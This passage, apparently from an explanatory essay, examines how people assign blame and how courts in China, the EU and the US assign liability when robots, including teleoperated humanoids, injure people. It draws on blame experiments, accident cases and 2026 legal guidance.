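- *In the loop*: the system's decisions need a human's authorisation.
- *On the loop*: a human intervenes only when necessary.
- *Out of the loop*: people give up control once the system is running.

Participants held Astra about equally responsible whether the nurse was in the loop, on the loop or out of the loop. They also rated the nurse about the same in the loop and on it. When the nurse was out of the loop, the nurse's rating differed from both by more than 1.39 standard deviations, over five times the average difference that Scheutz and Malle found between robots and humans. The ratings of the IT staff and the board also changed, by more than 0.73 standard deviations. Presumably people held the nurse far less responsible when the nurse had no part in the decision, and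 held the designers and the board more responsible.

People therefore take control into account rather than simply blaming whoever is closest. But they seem to treat a supervisor who can step in much like one who approves every decision. Elish's pilots were in the supervisor's position, which is harder than it sounds because a supervisor has to notice an error before acting on it. If people make no allowance for that, they will blame supervisors too much. However, the experiment had fewer than 90 people per version, so it could have missed a difference of up to about 0.3 standard deviations between the two roles.

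The second experiment, with 520 people, kept the three arrangements and also varied how well the hospital had set up the system, based on two conditions for meaningful human control from the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven. The system should respond to the reasons that the people concerned would consider decisive, and its behaviour should be traceable to at least one person who understands its abilities and limits. When the system failed these conditions, people held the IT staff and the board more responsible, but not Astra, and the nurse's rating hardly changed (p > .73).

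This is the closest any experiment comes to Elish's claim, since a nurse who works with a badly designed system arguably deserves less blame than one who works with a good one. The support is limited, though. The design accounted for only about 2% of the remaining variation in ratings of the IT staff and 3% for the board, so participants may not have thought the failures serious enough to excuse the nurse.

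The results also seem to conflict with those from the workplace stories NC State described, in which participants gave the robot a far larger share of the blame when the human only monitored it. But those participants had to split a fixed amount of blame, and the robot changed from the human's tool to an autonomous machine, whereas Astra made the same misclassification throughout.

### A stranger at the controls

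Astra has no body, and the operators in Shenzhen and on Flight 447 were there in person. Some humanoids now on sale have a body in the room but an operator somewhere else. The leading example is NEO, a household humanoid from the Norwegian-American firm 1X that is about 165 cm tall, weighs just under 30 kg and costs $20,000, or $499 a month. *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (Mielnik, 2026) reported that NEO was due in American homes at the end of 2026 and that operators would steer it at first. *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (Компьютерра, 2026) reported that in late October it was on sale but controlled by an operator in a virtual-reality headset.

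1X doesn't intend NEO to depend on operators for ever, and it announced in a press release that the robot can now generate and carry out actions using the company's own AI model. But 1X has not specified which tasks NEO will do by itself at launch, according to OODA Loop's *1X NEO household robot set to launch by the end of 2026*. A visitor who sees NEO at work may therefore not know whether a person is moving its arms.

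Suppose it spills boiling water on that visitor. The owner is the nearest human, since the operator may be many miles away. According to dev.ua, 1X planned at launch for owners to use an app to schedule when an operator could take over, choose the task and mark areas as off limits. Operators would need the owner's consent to take control. These rules protect privacy, but after an accident they would also make it easy to blame the owner for letting the operator in and not putting the kitchen off limits.

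Elish noticed a similar arrangement in cars. In 2015 Tesla proposed that drivers approve each automatic lane change with the turn signal, which would leave them responsible for a manoeuvre the car had worked out. The owner of a NEO would have even less control, since somebody else would be moving the robot. 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) don't mention remote operators, though buyers must agree to separate terms of sale when they pay.

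An opinion piece in The Robot Report suggests that 1X should sell NEO as a body for remote workers. The company would tell people when someone is steering the robot but keep the operator anonymous. Knowing about the operator would give people a human to blame, but anonymity would make it hard to blame any particular worker. Together, the two measures might shift blame towards the company, which trained the operator and chose the equipment.

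### One robot under two names

With a remotely operated humanoid, people see one body but have two agents to choose between. Moore, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Meet My Sidekick!*, studied how people assign blame when a robot seems to contain more than one agent. They used a Stretch 3, a wheeled robot with a mast, a sliding arm, a gripper and a camera on top, which is not a humanoid. The body stayed the same for all 36 participants, but there were three versions of who was in it, with 12 people in each:

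- A single character, Ping, controlled the whole robot.
- Ping and a second character, Pong, shared control, spoke from the robot's head and called themselves "we".
- Ping controlled the head and the base, while Pong controlled the arm and spoke from a speaker on the wrist.

In a sorting task, the robot repeatedly failed to pick up one block and dropped another off the table. When Pong had the arm, eight of the 12 participants blamed Pong alone. When the characters shared control, eight of the 12 blamed both (p = .04). In another task, the robot swept everybody's blocks off the table. Seven people blamed Pong alone when Pong had the arm, and three did when control was shared, but the overall pattern of answers did not differ significantly (p = .29). The researchers think this is because the sweep also involved the base, which belonged to Ping. With 12 people per version, the difference between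 seven and three could easily be chance.

A pitch change, a few pronouns and a cheap speaker can influence which part of a machine people blame. Moore and colleagues suggest that designers might use this deliberately, by giving the tasks most likely to fail to a lesser character so that people keep trusting the rest of the robot. That character would be a crumple zone in Elish's sense, except that the blame would fall on an invented character instead of a worker.

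These results don't show that such characters draw blame away from people, because the question gave participants no way to blame the researchers, who had planned the failures, or the hidden experimenter who triggered some of the robot's other actions. Participants could choose either character, both or neither, and all 12 who met Ping alone blamed Ping. A company whose staff operate its robots remotely could give the operator's sessions a separate name and voice, so that mistakes don't damage the robot's reputation, or use one name throughout, so that customers forget there is an operator.

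### Would a human-like body shield the operator?

Nobody appears to have tested whether a robot's human-like body makes people blame its remote operator more or less. In *Differences in Interaction Patterns and Perception for Teleoperated and Autonomous Humanoid Robots*, Bennett, Williams and colleagues used a humanoid that a person steered by wearing a suit, but they studied how people instructed and perceived it, not whom they blamed for harm. A hidden person also controlled Robovie, but the students didn't know this when they rated the robot. Dawtry and Callan measured blame for the operator of a military robot, but the robot was always humanoid, so they couldn't compare body types.

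The four views of what the body does suggest different results, depending on whether people know that somebody is steering:

| View | People who don't know about the operator | People who know |
|---|---|---|
| The body makes people see a mind | They blame the humanoid and may never look for an operator | They still put some blame on the humanoid |
| Autonomy and conduct matter | They blame the humanoid if it looks autonomous | They blame the operator, whatever the body |
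| The body changes the standard | It depends on what the robot did | The body matters little, since the operator is human anyway |
| Human-likeness softens blame | They excuse the humanoid and look for someone else | They blame the operator more |

The views differ most when people know that a human operator was involved. If human-likeness makes a machine seem competent, as a voice and name did for the simulated self-driving car Iris, then people who must choose between blaming the robot and blaming its operator may well conclude that the operator made the mistake. The technology would then seem faultless, as in Elish's cases. If people instead see a mind in the humanoid, they may blame it a little without blaming the operator any less. Studies that ask for separate blame ratings have mostly found this pattern for AI systems and their makers.

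When people know who was in control, the autonomy view seems most likely to be right, because participants have responded strongly to who was in control and weakly, if at all, to looks. But a human-like body might also affect how much control they think the operator had. An operator whose headset and hand movements drive a robot's head and arms can seem to be practically in the room, even though the video may lag, the view may be narrow and the operator may feel very little through the robot's hands. If the same person knocked someone over while steering a wheeled box with a joystick, they would have an obvious excuse.

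The proposed film experiment with a wheeled box and a humanoid could test this with one added detail. Half of the viewers who know about the operator would also learn that the operator's video was delayed by a second. If this reduced blame for the box's operator but not the humanoid's, the human-like body would be keeping viewers from giving weight to the operator's best defence.

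## What courts and regulators do when a robot hurts someone

Putting half the blame for a kick on the robot does not change who must pay for it. Only a legal person can be liable, so a court has to look for a human or a company whose conduct or defective product led to the injury. If it finds none, the victim bears the loss. Zheng Fei, a law professor in Beijing, told People's Daily that responsibility can't end with the machine.

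### The delivery robot in Chaozhou

In March 2024, a delivery robot in a restaurant in Chaozhou, southern China, knocked over a child under four who was running about, cutting the child's left eyebrow. The restaurant paid some of the medical bill and waived the cost of the meal, but it and the family could not agree on the rest. The family sued for a little over 10,000 yuan, arguing that the restaurant had put up no safety signs and done too little to protect customers. The restaurant replied that its staff had repeatedly asked the mother to watch the child.

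The court found that the restaurant had not proved it had met its duty to keep customers safe, and that the child's guardian had also been careless. After weighing the two faults, it split the loss equally between the restaurant and the family. The court considered much the same questions as the last step of the path model, since both the restaurant and the guardian had an obligation to prevent the collision and some capacity to do so.

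The court could reach this result without deciding what the robot had sensed or intended. A humanoid waiter would have raised the same questions about signs and supervision. The judge, Xie Zefen, later advised businesses to put up clear warnings, plan the robots' routes sensibly, inspect the machines and train their staff.

Liability can depend heavily on who held the controls, however. In June 2026 a two-year-old girl in Wuhan crouched to play with a robot dog outside a shop, and it hit her on the forehead. Her family says another child was steering it. Under China's Civil Code, a third party who causes an injury is liable for it. A business that failed in its safety duty has only supplementary liability, which covers what the third party doesn't pay, within the limits of the business's own fault. If the family is right, the other child's guardians would normally have to pay first, and the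 shop would be liable only after them.

China's Civil Code makes employers liable for harm their staff cause while doing their jobs. An employer can recover the money from an employee only if the employee acted intentionally or with gross negligence. If a staff member's mistake caused the kick in Urumqi, the boy's family could claim compensation from that person's employer. Operators in what Elish calls the moral crumple zone are thus protected from much of the financial liability, though the public may still blame them and they may lose their job or reputation.

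### Where popular blame still counts

Blaming a robot can affect a case indirectly, most obviously through a jury. American jurors often divide fault by percentage, and in the mock-juror experiment some of the fault people first assigned to an AI shifted to the victim.

Nguyen and colleagues cite research by Valerie Hans, who found that jurors held corporations to a higher standard of conduct than individuals but were also suspicious of people who said they had been injured. Jurors may therefore judge a robot's maker more strictly than they would a person, but the maker may benefit if they doubt the injured person's claim.

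Many disputes never reach a verdict, and a company deciding whether to settle will consider its reputation as well as the law. After the Shenzhen accident, Evolver said it had compensated the visitor but denied that its robot was at fault. A company has more reason to do the same when its robot looks menacing in a widely shared video.

The first account of an accident can also influence which evidence survives. If witnesses and the venue all say that the robot "went berserk", people may not think to save the remote control's records before the system overwrites them. People who blame a dangerous machine may also ask politicians for a ban, while those who blame an untrained operator may ask for a licence requirement. These effects are plausible, but nobody has measured how often they occur in robot cases.

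### China's measures of 2026

China has no general AI statute, and Zhao notes in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that its courts have sometimes reached different results when AI causes harm. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles of guidance, mostly on how judges should apply existing law to cases involving AI.

Article 3 makes fault the default, so unless a statute says otherwise, people and companies pay only if they did something wrong. Judges should consider, among other things:

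- how the system was used, how autonomous and transparent it was, and how much risk it carried;
- what its developer or provider did to prevent harm, and what was technically possible;
- how far the user could foresee and control the damage.

The list includes autonomy but not appearance. It also reflects a compromise. In the commentary *规则转译*, law professor Sun (2026) says that a fault standard keeps heavy liability from stifling innovation. But according to *技术不是“免责牌”* (2026), published by the court's newspaper, the court's adjudication committee also heard the argument that judges should curb developers' and providers' drive for profit and make them take more responsibility for safety.

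Physical products get stricter treatment. Under Article 9, the producer and seller of an AI product bear product liability if a defect in it causes harm. Under the Civil Code, the victim can claim from either and does not have to show that the producer was careless. The argument then moves to what counts as a defect, and the factors Sun lists are the product's nature and purpose, its ability to learn by itself and how much control the user had.

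Under that test, a robot that can kick but can't detect a child looks defective if its maker sold it for shows in front of crowds. The case against the maker is weaker if it sold the robot as a platform for developers and a customer programmed the kick.

Under Article 17, a party who can't obtain evidence for objective reasons can ask the court to collect it, and the court can do so on its own initiative when necessary. This matters because, as Zheng points out, companies hold the technical data and operating logs. A bystander's video of the kick won't show the command that caused it. 程 (2026) adds in *小螺号｜最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性* that if a party holding such records refuses without good reason to hand them over, the court may accept the other side's account of what they contain. Neither rule helps much if the robot never recorded the data or the company deleted it in the ordinary course of business.

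The opinion goes further for cars. The court confirmed that when a defect and a driver's mistake together cause an accident, the victim can claim from both the driver and the maker or seller at the same time. Judges can also require companies that control a car's data to provide complete records of the event. Drivers have complained about assistance systems that switch themselves off a second before a collision, which leaves the driver formally in control, according to 每日经济新闻 (National Business Daily)'s *“临危甩锅”成历史！* (2026). Elish described much the same problem with autopilots.

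The court's summary of the 24 articles contains nothing specific to humanoid robots. A draft traffic law sent to China's legislature in August would hold the manufacturer or importer responsible for traffic violations committed while a car is driving itself. A similar rule for humanoids could distinguish autonomous operation from remote control, but a robot that balances itself while a person steers it would be harder to classify than a car.

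Hangzhou's regulation on embodied robots, which combine AI with a physical body, took effect on 1 May 2026. It encourages companies to give each robot a code and to record its production, sale, maintenance and disposal. These records would help a victim find the maker and check whether somebody had skipped a repair. But the scheme is voluntary, and the records may not show who was steering the robot when it caused harm.

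In August, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published for comment a draft guide to building a system of standards for the humanoid robot industry. Unlike the court's opinion, the draft singles out humanoids, but as a class of product that needs technical standards, and it does not assign liability. China already has national safety standards for robots in general and for household service robots. But *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that standards were lagging behind the technology.

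Zhang Li, a professor of civil and commercial law, wants more specific rules for humanoids in shopping centres, tourist sites, schools and care homes. He proposes conditions for entry, safety assessments and compulsory accident reports. The reports would particularly help research on blame, since the best-known cases at present are ones that somebody happened to film.

### A defect in Europe, a percentage in America

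The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Robots sold earlier stay under the 1985 directive, so for some years two identical humanoids may fall under different rules.

A victim must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but they don't have to prove carelessness. The new directive counts software, including AI, as a product, and it requires courts to consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after its sale. This makes it harder for a company to avoid liability in a case like Matthias's galloping robot dog. Unless national law rules out this defence, the company can still avoid liability by showing that the science of the time could not have revealed the defect.

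The directive also helps victims prove their case. Someone with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect after an obvious malfunction in normal use. In China, a judge can choose whether to draw a conclusion against a company that withholds its records.

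Under the EU's product liability directive, if a defect and somebody else's mistake together cause an injury, the maker still owes the victim full compensation. Only the fault of the victim, or of a person for whom the victim is responsible, can reduce it. Suppose a defective delivery robot hits a toddler in a European restaurant while the mother is looking at her phone. Because the toddler isn't responsible for the mother, her inattention should not reduce what the maker owes the child, as the directive is worded.

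But the directive is aimed at makers, importers and some sellers. A claim against a restaurant that only uses the robot falls under national law, and the family may well have to prove that the restaurant was careless. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive to make such claims easier to prove when AI is involved, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

American rules vary by state, and many of them turn a jury's percentages directly into money. In some states *comparative negligence* reduces the victim's compensation by the victim's share of fault. In others *contributory negligence* bars a victim who was at fault at all. Many states fall between the two, for example by barring victims whose share reaches 50%. Suppose a jury finds that an adult diner, hurt by a robot at a cost of $10,000, was partly at fault:

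| Rule | Diner 45% at fault | Diner 50% at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Comparative negligence | $5,500 | $5,000 |
| Bar at 50% | $5,500 | $0 |
| Contributory negligence | $0 | $0 |

Five points of extra fault cost the diner $500 under the first rule and $5,500 under the second. So if jurors want to assign a robot 10% of the fault but shift half of that to the diner instead, the diner's award depends heavily on which state the restaurant is in. Nguyen and colleagues cite some evidence that juries consider these cut-offs. In states that bar victims from recovering damages if their share of the fault is above about half, juries have been less likely to find a victim more than 50% at fault than in states with plain comparative negligence. However, that comparison is observational, and the states may differ in other ways.

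States also differ over what happens when one defendant can't pay. Under proportionate liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so the victim loses any share owed by an operator who can't pay. Joint and several liability lets the victim collect that share from the company. Nguyen and colleagues suggest applying joint and several liability to those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. This would help victims when jurors shift an AI's fault to a user who can't pay, but not when they shift it to the victims themselves.

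Chinese law is closer to the proportionate approach when separate mistakes combine to cause one injury. Each party pays according to its responsibility, or equally if the shares can't be determined. Under Europe's directive, every company liable for a defect is responsible for the whole loss, and the companies divide it among themselves.

### Electronic persons

Lawmakers could in principle make robots legally liable. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider, among other options, making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused.

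Legal personhood for robots is less strange than it sounds, because companies are legal persons too. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (Lima, Cha and colleagues, 2021) describes supporters' argument that it would make the law more coherent as machines become more autonomous. Personhood might also help victims of a responsibility gap, since a robot with its own fund could pay them without anyone having to work out which human made the mistake.

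AI and robotics experts opposed the proal for electronic personality in an open letter. Critics argued that robots cannot suffer or pay, and that electronic personality could protect people and companies from liability they deserved. A company that put €20,000 in its robot's account and sent the robot into a crowd might lose no more than €20,000, however badly the robot hurt someone. The law could prevent this by keeping the company liable for the rest, but then the robot's legal personality would add very little.

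The Parliament had also suggested compulsory insurance, which seems the better answer because it can pay victims quickly without making the robot a person. The Commission never proposed a law on electronic persons, and in 2020 the Parliament itself said that AI systems didn't need legal personality.

### Punishing what the law can't punish

Lima and colleagues also tested what the public thinks. They gave 3,315 Americans a story about harm in medicine or war, caused by an AI program, a robot or a human. The story described the agent as either supervised by a human or completely autonomous. Participants rated it on scales from 0 to 3, with these averages:

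| | AI program or robot | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | 1.48 | 2.34 |
| Deserves punishment | 1.42 | 2.41 |
| Aware of its actions | 0.54 | 1.92 |

On scales from −2 to 2, those who read about a machine mostly doubted that punishing it would give it what it deserved (−0.89) or deter it (−0.75), though they thought it could learn from its mistakes (0.55). They also opposed letting machines own assets (−0.96) or have physical independence (−0.55), which machines would need before a court could meaningfully fine or imprison them. Lima and colleagues conclude that people want to punish machines even though they know it wouldn't work and won't grant machines the assets and independence that would make it possible.

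The averages probably hide some disagreement. Ratings of how much a machine deserved punishment had a standard deviation of 1.28. If people had spread their answers evenly over the four points of the scale, it would have been about 1.12, so many must have chosen answers near the two ends. People who thought punishment would deter the machine also wanted more of it (a correlation of 0.34). So part of the contradiction is between people who take the idea of punishing a machine seriously and people who don't, and individuals aren't necessarily contradicting themselves.

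The study didn't test the effect of a human-like body, because participants read no description of what the machine looked like. They rated robots and AI programs almost the same. They also thought that the people and companies around the machine, such as its manufacturer, deserved punishment, so blaming the machine didn't seem to excuse everyone else. Lima and colleagues suggest that the law could hold them all jointly liable, and they ask whether punishing the manufacturer would make people less keen to punish the machine. If it did, ordinary liability might satisfy much of the public's anger. Nobody seems to have tested this for an injury caused by a real robot.

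### Rules about seeming human

None of the liability rules above depends on whether a robot looks like a person. The closest rules concern conversation. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China proposed measures for AI services that imitate human personality, ways of thinking and styles of communication to interact emotionally with people. Providers would have to make clear to users that they are dealing with an AI, remind them to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and have a human take over if a user threatens suicide.

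The proposal is mainly about emotional dependence and manipulation. It could well cover a companion humanoid that chats with a lonely owner, but probably not a martial-arts robot at a fairground. It sets no limits on robots' faces or limbs and includes no rule on who pays for physical injuries such as a broken tooth.

The EU's AI Act similarly requires providers to design AI systems so that people know when they are interacting with one, unless this is obvious. Both rules guard against mistaking a machine for a human. A remotely operated humanoid creates the opposite risk, because people may not realise that a human is controlling it.

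Technical standards treat a humanoid's legs as a special hazard because the robot can fall, not because it looks human. Cutting the power stops most wheeled robots safely, but a two-legged robot may topple onto someone nearby. The International Organization for Standardization has been working on a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must actively keep their balance.

Human-like design could matter indirectly under product liability. The European test is based on the safety people are entitled to expect, taking into account the product's design and presentation. A lawyer might argue that a robot's two eyes led parents to expect it could see their child. Under a related idea in China's guidance on cars, makers and sellers can be liable to consumers for misleading claims about how automated or intelligent a car is, according to 央视新闻 (CCTV News)'s *最高法明确智能驾驶汽车致损责任承担规则* (2026).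 That rule concerns advertising, and treating a robot's face as a misleading claim would extend it considerably.

### Restrict the body, label the controller or keep the logs

The case for restricting human-like design is that a robot's body can mislead people. Children may go closer to a robot with a friendly face, and adults may assume that a robot with eyes will stop for them. A group of British experts whom two research councils brought together in 2010 made an early version of this argument. They wrote in their principles of robotics that designers should not use a robot's appearance to exploit vulnerable people, and that its machine nature should be transparent.

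This argument is stronger for safety than for blame. Changing only a robot's looks has hardly affected blame in experiments, so a regulator could not easily use blame to justify banning faces. A ban would also be hard to define, since a robot can have human limbs and hardly any face, as the G1 does. The machine that hurt the girl in Wuhan was shaped like a dog. It seems more sensible to require robots to have the abilities their bodies suggest. For example, a robot with eyes would have to be able to detect a child in its way.

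Requiring disclosure of who controls the robot has better support, because control strongly affects people's judgments. The British principles also said that people should be able to find out who is legally responsible for any robot. A coloured light could show whether the robot was acting by itself or under remote control, and a printed code could identify the deployer. In 2023 California and Nevada allowed a similar signal on cars, letting Mercedes-Benz fit turquoise lamps that show when its automated driving system is on. Such a light on the robot in Urumqi would have been visible in the video and left viewers with less to argue about.

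Others may reply that existing liability rules and good logs are enough. A court that can see who was logged in, what they commanded, what the sensors detected and how long the signal took doesn't need to consider the robot's appearance. Makers and deployers who expect to pay damages also have a reason to put up barriers and train their staff. This approach avoids rules about appearance that might soon look silly and uses powers that Chinese and European courts already have or are about to get.

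Logs are less useful for small injuries. The family in Chaozhou was claiming little more than 10,000 yuan, and an expert report on a robot's software could easily cost more than that. Logs also don't help a bystander decide how close to stand, and the public sees them, if at all, long after people have made up their minds about a video. For logs to be as useful as their supporters expect, the law would have to require companies to record changes of control and keep the data for a fixed time after an accident.

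A light could show everyone present that a human was steering the robot, while a log recorded the operator's name for a court. The operator could then remain anonymous to the public.
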